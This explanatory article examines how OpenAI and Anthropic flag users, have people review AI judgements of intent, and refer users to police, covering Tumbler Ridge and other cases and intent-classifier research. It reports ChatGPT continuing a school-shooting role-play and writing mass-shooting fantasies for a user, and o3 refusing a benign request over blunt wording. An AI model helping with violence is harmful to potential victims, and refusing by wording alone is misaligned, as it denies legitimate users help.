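# Human Review of AI Judgements About User Intent

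## What does it mean for an AI system to judge a user's intent?

Human review of AI judgements about user intent means that a trained person checks an AI system's conclusion that someone may mean harm before the company running the system acts on it. This matters most for chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which answer requests written in ordinary language. OpenAI now closes accounts, alerts parents and reports users to the police, partly because of what those users typed, and it says that trained people check the AI's judgement before the most serious of these steps. Whether people can do this well enough to be the last check depends first on what the AI is judging.

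When someone asks a chatbot what tactics child abusers commonly use to win a child's trust, the person may be a novelist developing a character, a parent who wants to know what to watch for, or an abuser seeking instruction. Anthropic uses almost this case in its published guidelines for Claude, where the question could come from "a malicious actor or a worried parent". It also acknowledges there that fiction about crime has real value and that some people use it "as a shield". All three people might type the same sentence, so a full answer would help the abuser as well as the other two, and a refusal would turn all of them away. Whatever the chatbot does, its reply fits some guess about who is asking.

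### Content, harm and intent

User intent is what a person means to do with the system's help. It differs from the content of a request, which is what the words ask for, and from the harm, which is what someone could do with the answer. A chemist can estimate the harm of a recipe without knowing who wants it. People who label requests for research immediately find that the words don't always reveal the intent. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users take a chatbot's refusals, paired queries with a harmless motive and a harmful one, and its codebook has a separate label for any request that "could reasonably have either benign or malicious interpretations".

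A system that infers intent from wording can answer a question phrased one way and refuse the same question phrased another way. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked the company's model o3 for the same technical information in two wordings. The model answered the drier version in full and refused the blunter one outright. The blunter version only sounded worse, naming no victim or purpose, but OpenAI had trained o3 to comply or refuse according to the intent a prompt implied.

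Their remedy shifts the focus from judging the user to judging the reply. In the last stage of training, one scoring model rates how safe a reply is (s) and another rates how helpful it is (h), each from 0 to 1, and the chat model's reward is the product h × s. A dangerous reply therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is and whoever asked for it. Intent still matters, though. Under the same policy, a user who announces a wish to blow up a building is refused even general information that anyone else could have. To report its results, the OpenAI team also had a model sort about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic into benign, malicious and "dual-use", meaning legitimate on its face but harmful in some users' hands. The model was given only the prompt. The team concedes that intent can be "relatively subjective" and that its labels leaned towards malicious.

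*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) isolated intent more cleanly by testing twenty models on 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task. Models with a respectable average safety score often gave an unsafe answer to at least one of the three versions. However, a language model wrote the intent into the prompts, and four human annotators found it there nearly every time. The test therefore doesn't cover users who leave their intent out because they have something to hide.

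### Where the judgement happens

A judgement of intent is an AI system's conclusion about whether a user means harm. The conclusion may be stated, but it is often only implied by what the system does. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that when a language model gives a single answer to an unclear request, it commits to one reading without mentioning the others. The paper is about ambiguity in general, but the same thing happens when the user's purpose is unclear.

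The chat model makes the first judgement about a user's intent when it replies. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the company's 2024 outline of how its models should behave, made "Assume best intentions" the default. Anthropic's guidelines say that Claude usually cannot verify what people tell it about themselves, but that unverified reasons still make a harmless or a harmful reading more likely. For example, Claude should answer someone who asks how to whittle a knife, but not if he says he wants to kill his sister with it, and it may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if he then claims to be joking.

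Classifiers make the second judgement, usually out of the user's sight. A classifier is a program that sorts messages into categories and scores them. A high enough score produces a flag, an automated mark that sends a conversation or account for further checking. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers among its detection tools, along with blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material. A hash match identifies a file, while only a classifier's score or a more elaborate model's judgement comes close to a claim about what the user wants.

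The third place is a model that reads a whole conversation or an account's history. OpenAI says it looks this widely because "a single message may seem harmless on its own" while a pattern over weeks does not. A longer record gives a monitoring model more evidence, but it also gives a novelist writing about a murder more time to produce what looks like a warning pattern. The results can also affect how the model in the first place responds. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT will answer more conservatively when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence.

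### What follows from it

The mildest consequence is a cautious answer that gives general information but omits operational detail. Some limits of this sort involve no judgement of the person. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the restrictions OpenAI announced in October on questions about past mass attacks apply "regardless of a user's age". They also apply regardless of the reason for asking. The next step up is ending the chat, and OpenAI plans to have ChatGPT close some conversations in which a person fixates on violence. After that comes a ban, which removes the person from the service, though they can appeal.

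OpenAI may then notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its systems and reviewers see possible signs of acute distress. In April 2026 the company said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. These notices mostly concern danger to the user, so they bear less directly on the question of harm to others.

The most serious consequence is a referral, in which a company reports a user to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI says it does this when conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and that it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown and, as Rijo (2026) complained in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, no baseline. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed insiders,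 provides a rough baseline of 15 to 30 a year. If the two figures count the same thing, OpenAI went from fewer than three referrals a month to more than sixty.

### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A false alarm occurs when the system or a reviewer judges a harmless user dangerous. A reviewer is a person who examines a flagged case and can uphold, dismiss or escalate it. A cautious answer causes the user some irritation, but a referral can bring police to a family's door without warning. According to Mint, OpenAI gave this risk as a reason for restraint.

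A miss is a dangerous user whom reviewers judge harmless, or whom nobody ever flags. The best-known case is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, which killed eight people. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the suspect's conversations the previous June, that about a dozen employees looked at them, and that the company banned the account without telling the police. The systems were right to flag the conversations and the company was right to ban the account, but people there also decided not to refer the case to the police, and that decision was the miss.

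A company cannot simply count its mistakes about users' intent, because it often never learns what they intended. OpenAI staff also debated the case of a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing a shooting at his school with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of the building. The company did not report him, and according to Mint, employees knew of no violence he had committed. He may never have intended an attack, or he may have intended one and changed his mind.

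The base rate is the share of all users who intend the harm in question, and for violence it is surely tiny. To illustrate its effect, suppose that 100 of a million users intend an attack, and that a system flags 95 of them and 1 per cent of everybody else. That 1 per cent is 9,999 harmless people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Now suppose that a reviewer checks the flags, correctly dismissing 99 in 100 of the false alarms and wrongly dismissing one real threat in ten. About 85 dangerous people and about 100 harmless ones go on to the next stage.

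A company can cope with a low base rate of malicious users when deciding how its AI should answer, because it doesn't have to judge each user individually. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the reply that works best across all of them, which makes its replies "more like *policies* than individual choices". Some help is too dangerous to give even if only one sender in a million would misuse it, while other help is fine to give even if most senders mean harm. This approach doesn't work for a ban or a referral to the police, which affects a particular person, so the company has to be right about that person.

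### Where the person stands

"Human oversight" covers at least three arrangements. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, called for oversight by people in the loop, on the loop or in command, as AIwire's *EU Promotes 'Human-Centric' AI* (2019) reported. datacraft's *Human oversight* briefly defines all three. A person in the loop intervenes in every decision, so nothing takes effect without approval. A person on the loop monitors the running system and steps in when something looks wrong. A person in command oversees the system as a whole and decides when and how to use it, which in practice means reviewing its overall record and changing the rules rather than ruling on individual cases.

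The standard example of someone in the loop is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet air-defence officer who in 1983 received a warning of a nuclear attack and correctly judged that the equipment was at fault. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) notes that he had thirty minutes to decide, and argues that people who merely watch fast automated systems get bored, lose the relevant skills and have no time to step in. Although it is an essay rather than a study, its point about time also applies to chatbots, where a person can approve each referral but not each reply before a user reads it.

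*Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, warns that people who talk about keeping a human in the loop rarely say which loop they mean. OpenAI's reviewers are in the loop for conversations that its systems have flagged, so their approval covers only those. By not flagging the rest, the systems in effect judge those users harmless, and no reviewer checks that judgement. A reviewer who sees only flagged conversations can therefore correct false alarms but cannot find the threats that the systems missed, and each real threat the reviewer dismisses becomes another miss.

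### The claim in "final safeguard"

A final safeguard is the last check before an action takes effect, with no later check that would reliably catch its errors. Anthropic tells Claude that it need not act as "the last line of defense", because Anthropic and the businesses that build on Claude have their own safeguards. Claude can therefore give people the benefit of the doubt, since those safeguards may still catch a wrong guess.

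A reviewer deciding on a referral has much less support. The police will make their own assessment, but they start from what the company sends them, and an unwarranted visit does harm before anyone corrects the mistake. Dismissal can be just as final, since the matter ends there unless the user sets off another flag. Calling the reviewer the final safeguard implies that this one person's judgement is good enough on its own. The phrase "human in the loop" describes only a person's position in a process, not the quality of their judgement, and LexBlog (2026) complains that in many real deployments it works "less as a safeguard than as a slogan".

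The argument for having people make the final decision is that machines misjudge intent. OpenAI gives this reason for having trained staff review flags, saying that automated systems may pick up signs of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". A person can notice, for example, that a description of a massacre is part of a novel. On this view, automated systems should find cases for review, and only someone who understands what people mean by what they write should decide what happens to the user.

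People misread intent too. The employees who read the Tumbler Ridge conversations disagreed about what they meant. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI's tools had flagged her former partner's account over "mass casualty weapons". Reports of the case add that the company suspended his access and then restored it after a human review. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats. These are allegations, and one case is little evidence of how often reviewers go wrong. But if her account is accurate, a human reviewer overrode a correct automated flag.

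## What happens after a system flags a user?

In a post of 28 April 2026, OpenAI described how flagging a user can lead to a police referral. *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, by the journalist Dupré, notes that the company published the post while reporters were asking about seven new lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and that the post mentions neither that attack nor any other by a ChatGPT user. The post is OpenAI's account of its own conduct, written under legal pressure, but it is still a useful starting point because readers can compare the procedure with what OpenAI did in particular cases.

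### OpenAI's procedure

Once OpenAI's automated systems flag a conversation or account, a trained reviewer reads it in the context of the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the account over time. OpenAI limits what reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality.

The reviewer has to decide both whether the user broke the company's rules and whether the user may carry out an act of violence. A gory role-play may break the rules when nobody is in danger, and a person planning an attack may ask only questions that the rules allow. The reviewer can find a breach from the text alone, but deciding whether the user may become violent requires a prediction about a stranger. The reviewer can uphold, escalate or dismiss the case, or "deprioritize" it as low risk.

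OpenAI reserves deeper investigation for a "limited subset" of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm. Staff assess the overall risk using "structured criteria", presumably a set list of factors rather than a general impression. OpenAI doesn't list the criteria, but it says they are flexible because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a means or a time to ChatGPT. A referral still requires a risk that is both imminent and credible. OpenAI also says that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

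A threat is credible if the person means it and could carry it out, and imminent if it is likely to happen soon. Someone who seriously intends an attack next year, and could carry it out, poses a credible threat but not an imminent one.

A ban takes much less, since any breach that OpenAI considers bannable is enough. The company then aims to disable the account at once, ban the user's other accounts and stop the user from opening new ones. Most bans involve only the company and the user. OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", although an appeal is supposed to be able to reverse it.

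Appeals also correct only wrongful bans, because a harmless user who loses an account has a reason to complain, but nobody complains when a reviewer dismisses a flag on a dangerous user. OpenAI describes no routine second review of dismissed cases that would catch these mistakes.

OpenAI has since added milder steps. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it disables a teenager's account over violence. Under the changes it announced in October, OpenAI may also temporarily suspend an account after ChatGPT has ended several of the user's conversations, so repeated judgements by the chat model can themselves lead to a suspension.

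### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human review. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had to decide whether the account broke the rules and whether it warranted a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

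About a dozen employees discussed the conversations and disagreed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*, some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI only banned the account. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the activity had not met the company's bar of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

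In this case the system flagged the user, and several of the people who read the conversations were also alarmed, but those with the authority to tell the police decided not to. This only partly overrode the system. They banned the account, accepting that something was wrong, but rejected the further conclusion that an attack was coming soon. They were right about the timing, since the attack was nearly eight months away. OpenAI's criterion for telling the police failed at least as badly as anyone's reading of the conversations. It required a threat to be close, and the ban then cut off the conversations in which the company might have seen the threat getting closer.

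Soon after the ban, she moved to a second ChatGPT account and used it until the attack, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), whose journalist reviewed material from her chat history. Her conversations over those months covered firearms, explosives and suicide, and ChatGPT wrote fantasies about mass shootings at her request. OpenAI has a system meant to catch banned users who return, but O'Leary conceded that the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. Dupré adds that OpenAI's customer service had encouraged users with deactivated accounts to open new ones.

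O'Leary does not say whether the system flagged any conversation on the second account. If it did, reviewers either dismissed the flags or never reached them. If it didn't, the detection that had worked in June 2025 failed for months on the same person. Only OpenAI can settle whether people or machines let this case through.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and brother at home, then five pupils and a member of staff at the local secondary school, and then herself. At least 25 other people were injured.

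OpenAI's reviewers had only part of the evidence. The Decoder reports that the user had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. Mother Jones describes a history of psychiatric hospitalisation. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a person in Washington State for conspiracy to commit murder. It alleges that the accused and the user talked every day on the chat platform Discord, including about weapons and possible targets, and that the accused supplied advice and money. The accused has pleaded not guilty.

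The best argument for referring more cases is that the police can consider a worrying conversation alongside information that a chatbot company will never see. But the alleged conspiracy dates from the last six months before the attack, so officers who visited in June 2025 would not have found it. Nobody can know whether a visit then would have changed anything.

### Looser criteria and the lawsuits

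The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the June ban eleven days after the shooting. In a letter dated 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers met OpenAI, O'Leary wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer the account. Under the new protocol, she said, the company would refer the June account "if it were discovered today". She also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds for automated flags.

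O'Leary says in the letter that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which was before the shooting. If the looser version was already in force by the winter, a banned account on file qualified for referral under it, and nobody at OpenAI reviewed the account again. Rechecking closed cases whenever the criteria change would be an easy precaution, but O'Leary did not commit to it.

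The change also relies more on the reviewer's judgement. Under a rule based on a target, a means and a date, two reviewers can check each other by pointing to sentences in the chat. Without those criteria, they have to judge the whole person from what that person typed. They could then catch a case like Tumbler Ridge, but they could also report someone who merely writes dark things at length.

*Between 998 and 911*, a policy proposal from NYU's Center on Tech Policy, would keep the rule strict. Companies would refer a user to the police only after human review, and only for credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence. They would choose their own response to talk that is troubling but not clearly illegal, and the proposal suggests the 988 crisis line as a possible route to support. This would spare many harmless users a visit from the police. But by OpenAI's account, the June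 2025 conversations in the case that prompted much of this debate showed no imminent planning, so the proposal would have left the company to decide whether to refer the user.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in late April for not alerting the police. Days later, seven lawsuits by victims' families became public. According to Mint, the claims are wrongful death, negligence, and aiding and abetting the shooting. Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, reported that British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September, alleging that they knew of the conversations and failed to prevent the attack. The province wants OpenAI to pay for rebuilding the school and for mental health services, and to release the chat logs. Florida had already sued in June over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and eight other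 US states sued in October over harm to users, particularly teenagers.

The Canadian suits are much stronger because OpenAI's staff had read the conversations, so the company cannot plead ignorance. A company that had never reviewed them would have a simpler defence. Companies that do review conversations now have a strong reason to refer a user whenever they are unsure, and the harm from an unnecessary referral falls mostly on the user.

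### Other users OpenAI did and did not report

OpenAI's staff had argued about this trade-off well before the shooting. Mint reports that in the summer of 2025, people from the investigations, operations, product policy and legal teams met to discuss about ten cases and work out when the company should go to the police. The investigators wanted the company to go to the police far more often. The lawyers argued for more privacy, as Altman reportedly had inside the company.

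One of the ten concerned a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting, and OpenAI had contacted the police about them. Mint doesn't say what first drew the company's attention or what the police found, so the case shows little more than that OpenAI sometimes referred teenagers to the police under the old criteria.

The Texas teenager who role-played an attack on his school was a harder case, and OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him. Besides the map of the building, he had uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and photographs of fellow students he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT continued the role-play. Judging by the published descriptions, his conversations look at least as alarming as the Tumbler Ridge user's in June 2025. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report that user either, and of the two, only the Tumbler Ridge user is known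 to have gone on to kill.

These two cases show why reviewers shouldn't be judged by what happened next. The Texas and Tumbler Ridge decisions may have been equally reasonable, or equally reckless, on the evidence. A fair test would look at what the staff knew at the time and whether they asked for more information.

OpenAI cites a case in Brazil as an example of a referral made under the looser criteria. Rijo found that the link in the company's October post leads to a Kyrgyz news site's summary of a BBC report. A 36-year-old farmer had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's justice ministry. The Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

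Neither what the system flagged nor how the reviewers reasoned has been made public. The man's lawyer says his client is innocent and objects that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is serious whether or not he is innocent, because a chatbot can steer a conversation, and a violent sentence reads differently if the previous reply invited it. OpenAI justifies human review by the need for context, but if the lawyer is right, the file it sent left out ChatGPT's side of the conversation.

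In a Florida case, OpenAI told the FBI about a user who had written to ChatGPT in March about killing his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill and received eight years' probation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*. This is the firmest outcome of all these referrals, but the conviction doesn't establish that he would have carried out the threat, because the charge punishes the threat itself. The reviewers' prediction about him remains untested, as it would after any referral that prevented violence.

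### Anthropic's reports to the police

Anthropic's privacy policy, effective 10 September 2026, allows the company to disclose information when it believes in good faith that doing so is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This is broader than OpenAI's stated test because it covers property and does not require the harm to be imminent. Tom's Hardware found a narrower standard, "danger of death or serious physical injury", in Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025. That report lists no emergency police requests for the period and excludes referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative.

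A policy of this kind sets out what a company may do, but much of what is known about Anthropic's actual practice comes from police files and from people the police visited.

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from August 2026, drawing on *The San Francisco Standard* and the police report the newspaper obtained. On a Friday afternoon, a Claude user in San Francisco wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. At nine o'clock the following Tuesday morning, Anthropic told the city's police that the man intended to kill its employees, and it banned his account. The man told the newspaper that he had been joking. By 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him. An Anthropic spokesperson described the episode as "our safeguards process working as intended".

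If the reviewers believed that a man with a rifle meant to kill Amodei, the gap of more than three days between Friday and Tuesday is hard to explain. The flag may have sat in a queue over the weekend, or the reviewers may have spent the time investigating; it is unclear from the published accounts which happened. Brinsa gives a reason to be cautious about mocking the referral itself: days after the messages, security guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed.

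The Florida referral moved faster. At 5:10 on the morning of Saturday 26 September, a 30-year-old woman told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and a little after one o'clock the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, as described by Tom's Hardware and Brinsa, Anthropic's software monitors chats for threatening phrases and content, these messages went to a human review team because of their severity, and the team reported them. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports that a single reviewer found the threat credible. Court records show a felony charge on 30 September. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

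If that is true, the reviewers misread a private habit as a plan, but her second message, which returned to the subject within a day and mentioned a weapon, gave them a reason for concern that was absent from the San Francisco case. Florida's law covers a written threat made in any manner in which another person may view it. In a private conversation with a chatbot, that other person is presumably a company reviewer, so human review, which was meant to protect her from a machine's mistake, may also supply an element of the offence.

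Tom's Hardware also reports a Claude conversation from August in which a 22-year-old in San Antonio allegedly asked about a shooting at a nearby elementary school. The FBI alerted the local police, who arrested him on a charge of making a terroristic threat. The report does not identify who told the FBI, so it is unclear whether Anthropic referred the case.

In a newer case, a man in his forties in South Korea wrote to Claude on 24 November 2026 that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters in California and send explosives there. Anthropic passed his messages and some of his details to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. The police traced his IP address to Namyangju, near Seoul, and searched his apartment on 2 December with a tactical unit on standby. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* reported that they found no explosives.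 The man said Claude's answers had made him angry and that he had sworn at it as a joke. The police saw no immediate danger and ended the search without booking him, though they were still considering charges.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) notes that the reports don't explain how Anthropic became aware of the conversation, or whether it sent the FBI Claude's replies along with the man's messages. The Brazilian lawyer raised the same doubt about OpenAI. The reports say that Anthropic contacted the FBI immediately. If so, passing the case between countries took most of the eight days before the search, a delay that poorly suits a procedure designed for imminent danger.

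A guilty man would also say he was joking, so neither man's explanation proves much. An empty apartment is better evidence, though it rules out only one kind of preparation. In both the San Francisco and Korean cases, the people judging the threat worked for the company it was aimed at. They had good reason to take it seriously but may have found it hard to judge calmly. A second opinion from outside the company would be most valuable in such cases, but the reports mention none before the police became involved.

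### What the companies leave out

Brinsa complains that outsiders can't see any of the decisions made between the flag and the phone call. By his reading, Anthropic's policies don't specify who decides to report a user, how quickly, or against what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall below it. OpenAI's April post covers part of this, describing the stages, the kind of expert who helps and the test for a referral. Dupré still found it thin, and it omits some basic facts, such as how many reviewers there are, how long they spend on a case and who makes the final decision when they disagree. In June 2025 managers made that decision over the objections of some of the staff who had discussed the conversations, and the post does not mention that this could happen.

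Aaronson and Moreno argue in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (February 2026) that outsiders find it hard to hold anyone to account partly because responsibility for a chatbot is spread among executives and system designers. On 23 November they published *AI Accomplices?* for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It deals directly with violent content and examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta tell the public on their websites. Brinsa presents it as a search for the same missing chain, from the flag to the person who decides to call the police.

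On 3 December 2026, 21 state and local prosecutors wrote to about ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* reports that they asked the companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. They also asked each company to publish its firearm safety policies in one place and keep auditing them. The prosecutors complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police. OpenAI does refer users, but it chose this practice and can change it.

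Tumbler Ridge casts doubt on the letters' assumption that human review is what is missing. OpenAI had human review in June 2025, but it lacked a rule requiring a phone call when reviewers were alarmed, or a reason for managers to listen to them.

### Counting referrals

Several things could explain the jump from a reported 15 to 30 referrals a year to more than 200 in a single quarter, if the two figures count the same thing. More people may be telling ChatGPT about violence, or OpenAI may be detecting more of those who do. The looser criteria may be letting through cases that reviewers used to dismiss. Reviewers who have watched their employer go to court over one dismissal may also be referring more cases to protect themselves. OpenAI has not published the number of flags or reviewed cases for each period, which would help separate these explanations. If referrals rose at the same rate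 as flags, that would point to more users or better detection. If a larger share of reviewed cases ended in referral, that would point to looser criteria or more anxious reviewers.

Neither total measures mistakes. Rijo lists what the October announcement left out, including the countries and agencies involved, how many referrals concerned a threat to a particular person, and how many led to an arrest or a charge. Without outcomes, 200 referrals could have prevented many attacks or frightened many families. A referral count also leaves out users who should have been reported but weren't. The old total was small in the year that OpenAI dismissed the Tumbler Ridge account, and it would not have looked wrong at the time.

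OpenAI says that the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news reports in support. One covers the Brazilian case. The man was released after 54 days, so his detention began around 20 June, and OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter it was describing began. He denies the accusation. The other covers a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, possibly that of the man who pleaded guilty in August. If so, his message dates from March, and that referral probably falls outside the quarter too.

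OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of conversations ChatGPT ends by itself.

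## How well can a machine read intent from what a user writes?

A hunter and a man planning a murder can both ask a chatbot which rifles are accurate at long range. If they type the same sentence and the system has no other information, it cannot tell them apart. More training data would not help, because the difference between the two men isn't in the text. A human reader who saw only that sentence couldn't tell them apart either.

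Suppose a share p of the people who send a sentence mean harm. A system that sees only the sentence has to treat all its senders alike. If it calls them all harmless, it is wrong about p of them, and if it calls them all dangerous, it is wrong about 1 − p. The lowest possible error rate is the smaller of the two. If 10 senders in 1,000 mean harm, the most accurate system calls everyone harmless, which is right 99 per cent of the time but misses all ten. Flagging some senders at random would produce both kinds of mistake without lowering the error rate. Even a perfect model could do no better than report p, which describes the senders as a group and doesn't identify which of them mean harm.

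Classifiers can do better than this on real messages because people who mean harm often write differently. Some state their purpose, and others ask for details that few hunters need. A classifier learns these differences in wording, so its accuracy depends on how often dangerous users reveal their intent, and a careful user can avoid doing so by copying the hunter's question word for word.

### Evidence beyond the sentence

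Earlier messages in the same chat are the easiest extra evidence to get. A question about rifles reads differently after the user has spent an hour expressing anger at a former employer, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the same point about requests that look ordinary on their own. Using earlier messages intrudes little on privacy, since the model already reads the whole exchange to reply.

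Using separate conversations has greater drawbacks. In the same post, OpenAI described "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them in later chats only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, without saying how long, and says they don't serve as general memory. But a harmless person who once typed something dark may now have a machine-written note about it and get warier answers. To find the few people whose past chats matter, a system also has to process the chats of many others. If a reviewer then reads the account's history, a stranger has seen it as well as a program.

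Verified identity would give some weight to a claim such as "I'm a pharmacist", but so far the identity check in OpenAI's October announcement concerns only age. Constantin reports that the company estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as behaviour, and that adults it mistakes for teenagers can get the normal service back by proving their age to Persona, an outside firm. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not promised to publish error rates for the estimate. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* calls the idea that safety and privacy are in tension "not entirely wrong", but warns that people have used child safety as a "cudgel" against privacy protections before.

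Proof of identity also says little about intent. A real pharmacist can poison someone.

### Training and scoring a classifier

To build a classifier, developers collect prompts and have people label each one safe or harmful. They train a model to match those labels, then test it on prompts it hasn't seen. The model gives each prompt a score, and developers choose how high the score must be for the prompt to count as harmful. A lower cut-off catches more harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones.

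Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags. Researchers often combine them as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Suppose a test includes 100 harmful prompts, and a classifier catches 84 of them but also flags 16 harmless ones. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.84. About one harmful prompt in six gets through, and about one flag in six is wrong. Harmful prompts are rare among real users, so a far larger share of the flags would be wrong there.

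Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tested whether a classifier gives better verdicts if it must first write out what the user wants. To get hard cases, they ran a preliminary classifier over an existing collection of prompts and kept those with an estimated probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Seven in ten of these had an "adversarial" label in the original collection, meaning roughly that the wording disguised the request. Annotators, who saw only the prompt, wrote one sentence on what the user wanted and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the team later reduced to safe or harmful. This produced 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

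Annotators who read the same prompt agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each annotator called half the prompts harmful, a kappa of 0.55 would mean they gave the same verdict on about 78 prompts in 100. The new labels also matched the original collection's labels on only 72 per cent of prompts. The paper's title includes the phrase "true intents", but nobody asked the people who wrote the prompts what they meant, so the labels record the annotators' best guesses.

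Training on these guesses helped. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, averaged an F1 of 0.749 on five outside tests. Teaching it to write the annotator's description of the intent before the verdict raised this to 0.792. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and is rewarded for the good ones. The model reached 0.818 when the reward was for a correct verdict in the right format, and 0.836 when the reward also depended on how well it described the user's goal. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 on the same tests, and the best existing safety classifier scored 0.809.

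Adding a reward for describing intent raised the score by about 0.02. The uncertainty ranges for the two versions overlap slightly, so the gain is probably real but small. Another method, which trained the model to reject wrong readings of a prompt, scored 0.812 in the run the team selected. Over ten runs with different training examples, it averaged 0.795, barely above its starting score of 0.792. The average across tests also overstates how well the best model does on the material closest to a chatbot company's problem. It scored 0.958 on XSTest, which checks for false alarms over innocent prompts, but 0.743 on ToxicChat, which uses real conversations between people and an AI.

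When the simpler version of the classifier called a harmful prompt safe, its description of the user's goal had often repeated the cover story. On ToxicChat, it also labelled some harmless prompts containing alarming words as harmful, in several cases after describing the user's purpose correctly. Together, the better training methods left about 30 per cent of its errors uncorrected, especially on disguised requests, dual-use requests and harmless prompts with alarming words. Ferrao and colleagues tested only single prompts and caution that the gains may not carry over to longer conversations or to decisions about escalating a case.

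### AI judges that disagree

A company can give a general-purpose language model a written definition of each category and ask it for a verdict, instead of training a classifier. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six such models the same queries and instructions. Each model was to answer "benign" or "malicious" only if the user's intent was definitely one or the other, and "dual-use" if it was unclear. These three levels come from OpenAI's safe-completions paper.

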